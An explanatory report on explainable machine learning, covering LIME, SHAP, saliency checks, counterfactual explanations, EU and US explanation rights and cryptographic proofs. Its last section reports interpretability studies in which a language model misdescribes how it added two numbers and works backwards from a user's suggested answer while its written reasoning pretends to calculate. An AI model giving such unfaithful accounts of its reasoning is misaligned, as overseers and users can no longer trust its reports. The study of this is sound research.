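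LIME can expose serious faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to tell online messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it classified 94 per cent of the test messages correctly. The explanations showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. A version trained without many of these words was less accurate on the test messages (88.6 per cent) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0 per cent). The same paper describes the wolf classifier that relied on snow, which was trained badly on purpose to test whether people would notice.

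However, the result depends on σ, even for the same model and borrower. Suppose the borrower has both F and G, and LIME uses all four combinations of the two features equally often. If a variant with one feature switched off has weight a, compared with 1 for the original, then the variant with both off has weight a², and the coefficient for each feature is (a − 1)/(a + 1). In a very narrow neighbourhood, a is close to 0 and the coefficient is close to −1, so the reader correctly learns that removing either feature raises the output by 1. In a very wide neighbourhood, a is close to 1 and the coefficient is close to 0.

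Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model is strongly curved even near the case, there may be no weighted sum that fits it. They also noted that patches of the image cannot explain a model that calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that fitting the weighted sum introduces uncertainty that users should not overlook.

### SHAP and the choice of background data

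Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, pointed out that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form:

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ, where z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is missing.

Lundberg and Lee then required the contributions to have three properties. Local accuracy means that φ₀ and the contributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a missing feature contributes nothing. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature makes at least as much difference as before, whichever other features are known, its contribution does not fall. Only Shapley values have all three properties, a result that *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) works out in full detail. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations.

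Kernel SHAP, their method for any kind of model, solves LIME's fitting problem without the penalty for complexity and with different weights. If k of M features are known, the weight is

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)],

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. For four features, each set of one or three gets 0.25 and each set of two gets 0.125. With no features or all four, the weight is infinite, which forces the sum to match the average and the actual output exactly. Nearly empty sets therefore count as much as nearly full ones, whereas LIME gives a variant less weight the more of it is switched off. SHAP accounts for the whole distance between the average and the case, and so depends on how the model behaves far from the case.

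Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP fills in values from other cases, called background data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has chosen the function v, which includes choosing the background data.

An example from Lundberg and Lee can be used to show that changing the background can change the sign of a feature's contribution, even when the patient and the model stay the same. A sickness score is 5 for a patient with only one of two symptoms, fever and cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. If the background consists of healthy people, then for a patient with both symptoms, the first symptom considered adds 5 and the second subtracts 3. Averaged over both orders, each contributes +1. If all four combinations are equally common in the background, the average score is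 3. The patient's score of 2 is 1 below that average, so each symptom contributes −0.5.

In their study, people divided the credit for this score themselves, and their answers agreed much more with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method for neural networks. This is some evidence that Shapley values divide credit in a way people find natural. But a reader who sees +1 for the cough may expect the score to fall to 1 without the cough, when it would actually rise to 5.

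With correlated features, it also matters how the gaps are filled. Recall the bank's four borrowers, who earn 20, 26, 36 and 44 and live in postcodes with different typical incomes. Model A's score is simply the income, so it averages 31.5. For the borrower who earns 26, there are 5.5 points to account for:

| Where the missing values come from | Contribution of income | Contribution of postcode |
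|---|---|---|
| All four borrowers | −5.5 | 0 |
| Only borrowers who share the known values | −2.75 | −2.75 |

The second row follows SHAP's definition, which uses the model's expected output given the known feature values. Her postcode, which the model never uses, gets half the credit because it reveals her income. The first row follows the common shortcut of treating features as independent. This better describes what the model uses, but it relies on outputs for unlikely combinations, such as a high income in the poorest postcode. Anyone who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcodes needs to know which method produced the numbers.

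Even after those choices, programs usually draw a random sample of the background to save time. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) warns that repeated runs with different samples can explain the same prediction of the same model differently.

### What it means for a contribution to be faithful

A faithful explanation has to describe correctly what produced the output, but a number such as −0.25 describes nothing until someone says what it means. A contribution could mean that the model uses the feature, that a small increase in the feature would raise the output, or that the weighted sum gives nearly the same outputs as the model for similar cases. A contribution is faithful under a given reading if that reading is true of the model, so it can be faithful under one reading and not under another. A reading can also be plausible without being true, as the borrower's was.

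Ribeiro and colleagues called the last of these readings local fidelity and considered it the minimum an explanation should achieve. They tested the reading about which features a model uses. They trained decision trees and logistic regression on product reviews so that each prediction depended on at most ten words, and LIME found over 90 per cent of those words. This is good evidence that LIME can identify the features used by fairly simple models, though they did not check the sizes of the contributions in this test.

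An explanation can match a model's outputs and still name the wrong features. Rudin gives the example of ProPublica, a news organisation that fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores for reoffending. The linear model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that does not. Because COMPAS is secret, it is hard to determine whether it depends on race.

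### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of those labels. Such a network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

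Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. People had found such maps convincing because outlines usually follow the object.

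Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline picture, often a black one, to the actual picture, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two pictures. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several layers of the network, the bird in their example was still visible in the map. The signs, which distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it, no longer had any relation to the original ones, but an analyst who only looked at the map would not have noticed.

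*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the original tests depends on the pictures used. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the right object, and its maps for the trained network clearly differed from those for a random one. A method that fails the original tests may therefore still be useful for some tasks. Passing them also does not show that a method is accurate, since its maps can change with the network and still misrepresent it.

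### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly explain models in their jobs. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and towards approving it in another.

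Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and four based on gradients. For a news classifier, they listed the 11 words that each method ranked as most important. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of these words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. For single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of the picture, was 0.001.

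Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the linear model 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, the gradient is 2 and −3, so the second feature seems to matter more. The contributions at x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/3 are 1 and −1, so the two features seem to matter equally. The results differ because the gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the contributions measure the distance from the average. But users rarely choose a method for such reasons. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people with experience of machine learning. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. They chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the conflicts that included it.

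*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods disagree less about it. Users would then see fewer conflicting explanations, but methods that agree can still make the same mistake.

### The impossibility theorem for contributions that add up

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete, meaning that the contributions add up to the difference between the output and its average over the background. They are also linear, so if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that no method with both properties is guaranteed to reveal what changing a feature would do, although many people consider these properties strengths.

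In their set-up, a user sees the contributions for a case x and has to choose between two hypotheses about feature j. For instance, the output may rise or fall as the feature increases within a distance δ of its present value. The specificity of the user's method is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst model that fits the hypothesis. The theorem assumes that:

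- the feature varies continuously around its present value, and the background includes some values outside the range being asked about
- the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of moderate size can.

Then, however the user interprets the contributions,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

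If a model's only feature is income, completeness requires income's contribution to equal the score minus the average score. If an applicant scores 34 and the average is 28, her income contributes +6. That contribution is the same whether the score is rising or falling at her income, as long as the scores at other incomes keep the average at 28. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that in a rich class of models, any contribution can occur with any behaviour near the case.

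The theorem concerns guarantees for a whole class of models. It doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, and the contributions may still have the right sign for a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at how often they do. They proved that for a simple family of curves, axⁿ − x with a random a, the contribution has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the curves under certain backgrounds. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets and checked whether the contributions predicted the effect of raising or lowering a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

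People do draw such conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that a rule for admitting patients had no effect on the survival results. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes how a feature that influences the decision can still get a value near zero, because the changes it makes in different sets of features can cancel out. This happens to F for the borrower with F and G if the background is a person with neither. F adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, so its contribution averages to 0.

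Someone who wants to know how changing an input would affect the output can make the change and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a model whose output varies smoothly enough, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of cases where a ten-pixel watermark noticeably affects the output, with no false alarms. Gradients are also reliable for small enough changes. Neither approach produces numbers that add up to the output, but most questions about a decision can be answered without such numbers.

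### Rankings of correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another impossibility result, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. Here "complete" has a different meaning, that the ranking orders every pair of features. The core of the proof takes four lines, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it.

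The bank's models A and B illustrate the conflict. They fit the records equally well, so retraining might replace one with the other. For borrower 2, a faithful ranking would then change, because income comes first in model A and postcode comes first in model B. A ranking that stayed the same would be unfaithful to one of the models. The only way to be both faithful and stable is to leave income and postcode unranked.

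If the bank wants to know which features predict default, leaving them unranked is probably the most honest choice, because its records are not enough to establish that. But it is the wrong choice for the refused applicant, who wants to know about the model used to refuse her. Each feature made a definite contribution to that model's decision, even if it would have contributed differently in another model. It is therefore reasonable to expect claims about the world, but not explanations of a particular decision, to stay stable across retrained models.

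### Whether an explanation of a black box must be wrong

Rudin argues that all these methods share a flaw that no improvement can remove:

1. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, people could use the explanation as the model and discard the black box.
2. An explanation that people still need alongside a black box therefore differs from it on some inputs, and is wrong there.
3. Users cannot tell which inputs these are. If the explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong.
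4. Users therefore cannot trust the explanation, and so cannot trust the black box either.

The argument works against an explanation that stands in for the whole model, such as ProPublica's linear version of COMPAS. Its second step does not hold for explanations that cover less. For example, "a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score" leaves out nearly everything about the model and can still be exactly true. Ribeiro and colleagues had already conceded in 2016 that only a complete description of a model could be completely faithful, and asked instead for faithfulness near the case being explained. Baehrens and colleagues noted that a gradient taken directly from the model follows it precisely, by definition.

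A weaker version of the third step still holds. A partial account can be true, but the user needs some way to find out whether it is. The user can check a statement about what a change would do by running the model again, if its owner allows that. There is often no such simple check for a Shapley value, and people tend to read more into the number than it means. Krishna and colleagues point out that people can also make explanations misleading on purpose. This is another reason not to accept unchecked explanations from a company with something to hide.

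Rudin also objects that an explanation can be accurate and still leave the prediction unexplained. Both maps of the dog may correctly show which pixels matter, but they don't show why the network would call the picture a husky and not a flute. She proposed calling such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. Those terms fit an imitation of the whole model better than they fit a gradient, which describes only one prediction.

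## Counterfactual explanations and the right to an explanation

Someone refused a loan may care less about how much each feature contributed to the decision than about what would have got her the loan. A counterfactual explanation describes a smallest change to her case that would have changed the decision, such as "with savings of $30,000, you would have got the loan". Anyone who can run the model can check this. European law now gives people some right to an explanation, and a counterfactual is one way to provide it.

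### The smallest set of words

Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, developed this idea for programs that classify documents. Such a program may use tens of thousands of words as features, so a list of every word's contribution would be unreadable. Martens and Provost instead look for a set of words in the document whose deletion changes the document's class, when deleting only part of the set would not.

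The definition also works for other things that a person either has or lacks, such as the pages someone has "Liked" on Facebook. Suppose a model adds 2 points for Like A, 1.5 for Like B and 0.5 for Like C, and predicts some trait for anyone with 3 points or more. A user with all three Likes has 4 points.

| Removed | Points left | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Reversed |
| B | 2.5 | Reversed |
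| C | 3.5 | Unchanged |
| A and C | 1.5 | Reversed, but A alone was enough |

The prediction therefore has two equally short explanations, A and B. C is in neither of them, although it contributed half a point.

Trying every set of words soon becomes impractical, since a page with 100 different words has about 75 million sets of five. Martens and Provost use a shortcut:

1. Delete each word by itself and record the model's new score. Any deletion that changes the class is an explanation.
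2. Take the deletion that lowered the score most, and try it together with each of the other words.
3. Keep extending whichever set has lowered the score most so far, but skip any set that contains an explanation already found.

For a linear model, the first explanation this search finds is always one of the shortest. The search removes the words with the most points first, so if the top three are not enough, no other three can be. For other models, the search may miss shorter explanations. Martens and Provost looked for these with a much slower search and could shorten fewer than 1 per cent of the explanations, usually by one word.

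Martens and Provost tested the method on 25,706 web pages from a firm that keeps advertisements away from adult content. A linear model with a vocabulary of 73,730 words classified 96.2 per cent of new pages correctly. They first tried to summarise the whole model as a decision tree, but even a tree with 327 nodes agreed with it only 87 per cent of the time. Explaining how individual pages were classified worked better. With a limit of 30 words, the search found an explanation for 84 per cent of the pages, usually within seconds, and the shortest explanations averaged 15 words.

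Some of these words looked odd at first, such as "welcome", which counted as a sign of adult content because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age. Other explanations helped find mistakes in the data. Several pages that the model seemed to have misclassified as adult had explanations full of explicit words, so the human labels were probably wrong.

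This kind of explanation is always faithful to the model, because the search has run the model on the shortened page. But it gets longer as the evidence for the classification gets stronger. Explanations needed about 15 words for pages the model correctly classified as adult, and nine for pages it misclassified as adult. If nearly every word on a page points to adult content, no short explanation exists.

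The method also explains little when a document gets the default class, here "not adult", because the only reason it can give is that the page contains none of the many combinations of words that would have led to the label "adult". Martens and Provost did not intend the method for credit scoring either, where regulators often want to understand every decision a model could make before a bank starts using it.

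### Facebook Likes behind a prediction

Provost used Facebook Likes as his example at the 2014 fairness workshop. On mathbabe, O'Neil recalled an algorithm that explained why a black-box model had predicted from a person's Likes that the person was gay. She remembered that it displayed the Likes in order of importance.

The closest published match is *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals* (Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues, 2015), a working paper that Provost wrote with three colleagues five months later. In its example, a model has classified a user called Manu as gay, and the method looks for a smallest set of Likes without which the model would no longer draw that conclusion. O'Neil therefore had the subject right, but the published method produces a set, not a ranking. In the example with three Likes, a ranking would put A first and B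 second without showing that removing B alone is enough. The models in the paper are also linear, although the method can explain more complicated ones. Provost may have described an earlier version at the workshop.

O'Neil also wondered what happens to someone with very few Likes. Such a person usually gets the default prediction, so there is nothing to remove and no explanation of this kind.

The paper proposes a "cloaking device" that would let users hide chosen Likes from the model while their friends could still see them. In a shorter paper with the same title, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) measured how many Likes users would have to hide. They had data on 164,883 Americans and predicted 23 traits, such as religion, drug use and intelligence. For each trait, they assumed an advertiser would target the 10 per cent of users with the highest scores.

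On average, these users had to hide only seven or eight of their 200 or more Likes to drop out of the target group. Users the model had misclassified had to hide about six, and those it had classified correctly about ten. But when the researchers switched to naive Bayes, a slightly less accurate kind of model, the average rose to 51. Naive Bayes treats related Likes as independent evidence, so when someone likes three similar bands, it counts much the same evidence three times. A company could therefore make it much harder for users to drop out of a target group just by changing its model.

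Hiding the Likes has an advantage over asking the company to drop one inference because, as *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023) points out, dropping one does not protect a user from closely related inferences later. Either way, users depend on an honest account of which Likes mattered. Privacy International's *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* describes how researchers ran their own advertising campaigns to test Facebook's "why am I seeing this?" button for advertisements. They found its explanations often incomplete and sometimes misleading.

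### Changing values instead of removing them

An applicant can't delete her income, but it could have been higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave a general method that lets features take new values. For a case x, it looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, and y′ is the output the person wanted.
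- d(x, x′) is the distance between the real case and the altered one.
- λ sets how much it matters to reach y′. The computer solves the problem repeatedly with a larger λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

The distance has to compare unlike things, such as dollars and years. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each feature k by a measure of how much people usually differ in it, and add up the results:

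d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) of a feature is the median distance between people's values and the feature's median. A sum of this form tends to confine the change to one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance can determine the explanation. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) describes an applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000. The bank lends if salary plus five times savings comes to at least $225,000. Her total is $200,000, so either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000 would have been enough. If distance is the change divided by the median absolute deviation, and that deviation is $20,000 for salaries and $10,000 for savings, the change in salary has a distance of 1.25 and the change in savings only 0.5, so the explanation is about savings. If the deviation for savings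 were only $2,000, the second distance would be 2.5 and the explanation would be about her salary, even though the bank's rule is the same.

Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on a small neural network that predicted students' first-year law school grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. A plain squared distance produced nonsense, such as an earlier grade average of 8.4 for one student, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the distance above, the earlier grades stayed the same and the explanations became plausible. One Black student would have needed to be white and to score 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

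That explanation proves that the network's prediction for this student depended on race. Explanations of the same network's predictions for the three white students did not mention race, so a counterfactual that leaves out race is not evidence that a model ignores it. Most decisions have several counterfactuals, and a lender that chooses which one to send can leave out an embarrassing one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, mainly because the nearest may involve something the recipient cannot change.

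### Advice an applicant can act on

"You would have got the loan if you were ten years older" is a valid counterfactual but useless as advice. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, call a person's ability to change a model's decision by changing features within her control recourse. To find it, they solve

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a in A(x),

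where a is a set of changes, +1 is the decision she wants and A(x) contains only changes she can make. She can't become younger, for instance, and while she can earn a doctorate, she can't give one up. For linear models, a standard solver either finds the cheapest set of changes or proves that there is none, in less than a tenth of a second in their experiments.

A readable model does not guarantee recourse, the ability to change the model's decision. If a bank refuses everyone under 25, the rule is clear, but a 22-year-old can only wait. Ustun and colleagues suggest sending refused applicants a list of changes, any one of which would be enough for approval, such as reducing their debts from $3,250 to $1,000 or their credit cards from five to three. If giving up two credit cards is enough, applicants could be able to game the bank's rule.

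A counterfactual may be poor advice even when a person can change every feature in it, because changing one feature can change others. Karimi and colleagues add to their example the fact that people save 30 per cent of their salary. If the applicant's salary rises by $10,000 to $85,000, her savings rise by $3,000 to $28,000. The bank's sum is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, and she gets the loan. The counterfactual gave the salary she needed as $100,000, which is correct only if her savings stay the same. If she takes it as advice, she will aim for a raise of $25,000 when $10,000 would be enough.

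Acting on a counterfactual can also fail. In a second example, a model of rice yields suggests that a field at a higher altitude would produce more. But higher fields are colder, so moving there may not improve the harvest. Karimi and colleagues proved that changing only the features named in a counterfactual is generally guaranteed to work only if those features do not influence any others. They therefore work out all the effects of possible actions and look for those that require the least effort.

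That search requires equations for how the features influence one another, and banks seldom have them. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a proof that no method can guarantee recourse without such a full causal model. If researchers know only which features influence which, they can still find actions that will probably work.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left causes out of their counterfactuals, partly because one use of a counterfactual is to find errors in the records. If the bank recorded $25,000 in savings and the applicant had $30,000, correcting that entry does not change her recorded salary, so a counterfactual that ignores causes gives her what she needs to contest the decision. It is less suitable as a plan for next year, because it ignores how changing one thing may affect others and the bank may have replaced its model by then.

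### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that a computer makes alone. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises Article 22 as giving people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. When companies make such decisions, Articles 13 to 15 require them to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

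The word "explanation" occurs in the GDPR only in Recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. The recital lists safeguards for automated decisions, including a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Wachter and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the GDPR contains no binding right to an explanation, and that its binding articles require only a general overview of how a system works.

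Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have since strengthened people's position. The CJEU (2023) quoted Recital 71 in a judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores but leaves the decision to lenders, so Article 22 might not have applied to its scores. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

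The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good, so she had good reason to ask how the company had reached its result. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information, and another court then asked the CJEU how much the company had to tell her.

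The court ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable a person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company has to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*), so a general overview is not enough. But the company does not have to hand over the algorithm, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes.

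The judgment itself, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), adds that a complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation. Telling the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, could be sufficient. The ruling supersedes the view of Wachter and colleagues that people have no binding right to an explanation, but supports their proposal to explain decisions with counterfactuals.

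Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions with significant effects that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system, a category that includes most systems for judging people's creditworthiness. The organisation has to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also applies to decisions that aren't fully automated, so a bank can't avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal.

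Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The provisions listed for postponement included the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. If the delay takes effect, it is doubtful whether an applicant refused credit could use Article 86 before the definition applies.

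### Reasons for a credit refusal in the United States

Since long before machine learning became common, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons when they refuse someone credit. They usually do so in an adverse action notice. Ustun and colleagues quote the requirement as "the principal reason for the denial", and note that such notices often do not help people act. A notice might cite "too much debt" without stating how much would be acceptable, or give a reason that the applicant cannot change.

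| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Significant decisions that a computer makes alone | The procedure and principles applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on a high-risk AI system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, with or without a computer | The principal reasons |

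None of the three laws requires recourse, so a lender can comply with all of them and still leave the applicant with no way to get a loan. Ustun and colleagues want the American notice to include their list of changes that would be sufficient for approval. That list serves a different purpose from the reasons the Act requires, because the easiest thing to change need not be the main reason for the refusal.

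### Trade secrets

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal how their model works. The CJEU requires a company that claims a trade secret to disclose it to a court or regulator, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025). The court or regulator then balances the company's interests against the person's, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. Companies therefore can't withhold an explanation just by claiming secrecy, but the person may still have to rely on someone else's interpretation of the model.

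Counterfactuals are attractive because each one reveals so little about the model. Wachter and colleagues present them as a compromise between the interests of companies and those of the people they judge. But a few counterfactuals together can reveal a simple model completely. The applicant in Karimi and colleagues' example learns that either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in savings would have been enough. If she knows that the rule is a weighted sum of the two, she can work out the entire rule: the bank counts each dollar of savings five times as much as a dollar of salary, and the total has to reach $225,000.

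For a linear model with 20 features, 20 suitable counterfactuals would be enough to copy the model, and refused applicants could pool theirs online. Copying a large neural network would take far more. The models that are easiest to explain are therefore also the easiest to copy. For a bank's lending rule, this seems a minor drawback, since applicants have a strong interest in the reasons and the rule's value lies partly in the bank's data. A fraud detector is a harder case, because fraudsters would want its counterfactuals most.

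### Proof without disclosure

Josh Kroll and Ed Felten presented a different approach at the 2014 workshop, which they and their colleagues later set out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017). They argued that an organisation can prove it followed a fixed procedure without revealing the procedure. For the bank, this would work roughly as follows:

1. Before it decides on any applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. This is a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from it, and the bank cannot later pass off another rule as the one inside.
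2. For each applicant, the bank also produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the committed rule gives this decision for this applicant's data, and reveals nothing else about the rule.
3. The applicant or an auditor checks the proof with a public program.

If the bank had applied a harsher rule to one applicant, it could not produce a valid proof for her. O'Neil gave the example of punishments for drug use, where such a system could expose courts that apply different rules to different people. A counterfactual explanation cannot show whether everyone was judged by the same rule, because it concerns one person at a time and comes from the organisation that made the decision.

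The proof doesn't show whether the rule is a good one. As O'Neil observed, people would call the use of an algorithm fair only if the algorithm itself were fair. The bank could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone even if that rule marked down everyone from poor postcodes. It can also prove particular facts about a secret rule, such as that race is not one of its features, but someone first has to decide which facts matter. The refused applicant still doesn't know why the bank refused her, even though she can be certain that it treated her like everyone else.

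The two approaches could complement each other. A zero-knowledge proof works for invented data as well as real data, so the bank could prove that the rule it committed to would have accepted the applicant with savings of $30,000. She could verify this counterfactual without seeing the model, but she could not tell whether the bank had withheld another one that mentioned her postcode. Such proofs also take much more computing than the decision itself, which is a drawback for large models.

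## Explanations that language models give in words

If the bank used a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the refused applicant could ask it to explain the decision. She would get a fluent letter about her debts and her missed payment. The letter may not describe the computation that led to the refusal, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text.

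### How a language model produces an explanation

A language model takes the text so far and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process produces both the model's answers and its explanations of them. When the applicant asks why, the model's input already includes the refusal, and the model is likely to continue with the kind of text people write to justify one. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that such an explanation is unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

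If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 55 per cent and "accept" 45, a random draw decides the applicant's case, and the model will probably justify whichever word was drawn. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports a test of this in a game about secret choices. The researchers let the random draw determine a choice and put that choice into the text. The model's later preference matched the choice in about 99 per cent of runs, and its explanations were consistent with it. When the researchers instead supplied a choice and a reason at the start, the model gave the supplied reason.

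An explanation written after the answer, called a rationale, cannot have influenced that answer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out steps before answering. The steps become part of its input, so they can change the answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer. Even then, the steps may omit the factor that decided the answer, or lead up to an answer that the model had computed before it wrote the first step.

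### The sum of 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a rationale with the computation it was supposed to describe. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model whose internal units often stand for something people can recognise, such as "the sum ends in 5", and traced which units influenced which others. They checked the traces by suppressing groups of units in the original model and observing how its output changed.

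For 36 + 59, the trace showed two computations running in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum as near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its internal calculations until its sums were correct, but it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text. Its explanation is plausible, since the method it describes works for any two numbers, but unfaithful, because the model used a different one.

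The same technique showed a model reasoning backwards from a user's answer. The model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the result was 4. In its written reasoning, the model appeared to calculate the cosine as 0.8, but according to the trace, it got that number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. (The cosine is about 0.76 in radians, or 0.92 in degrees.) When the researchers changed the suggested result, the reasoning changed to match. With the square root of 64, which the model can compute, it arrived at 8 whatever the user had suggested.

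Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation from these traces for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The examples show that a model's account of itself can be wrong, but not how often it is.

### People who misreport their reasons

Psychologists had found something similar in people. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave the stockings' position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

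In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later named an example from a category, such as detergents. Students who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name the brand Tide. On average, such pairs doubled the frequency of the expected word, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

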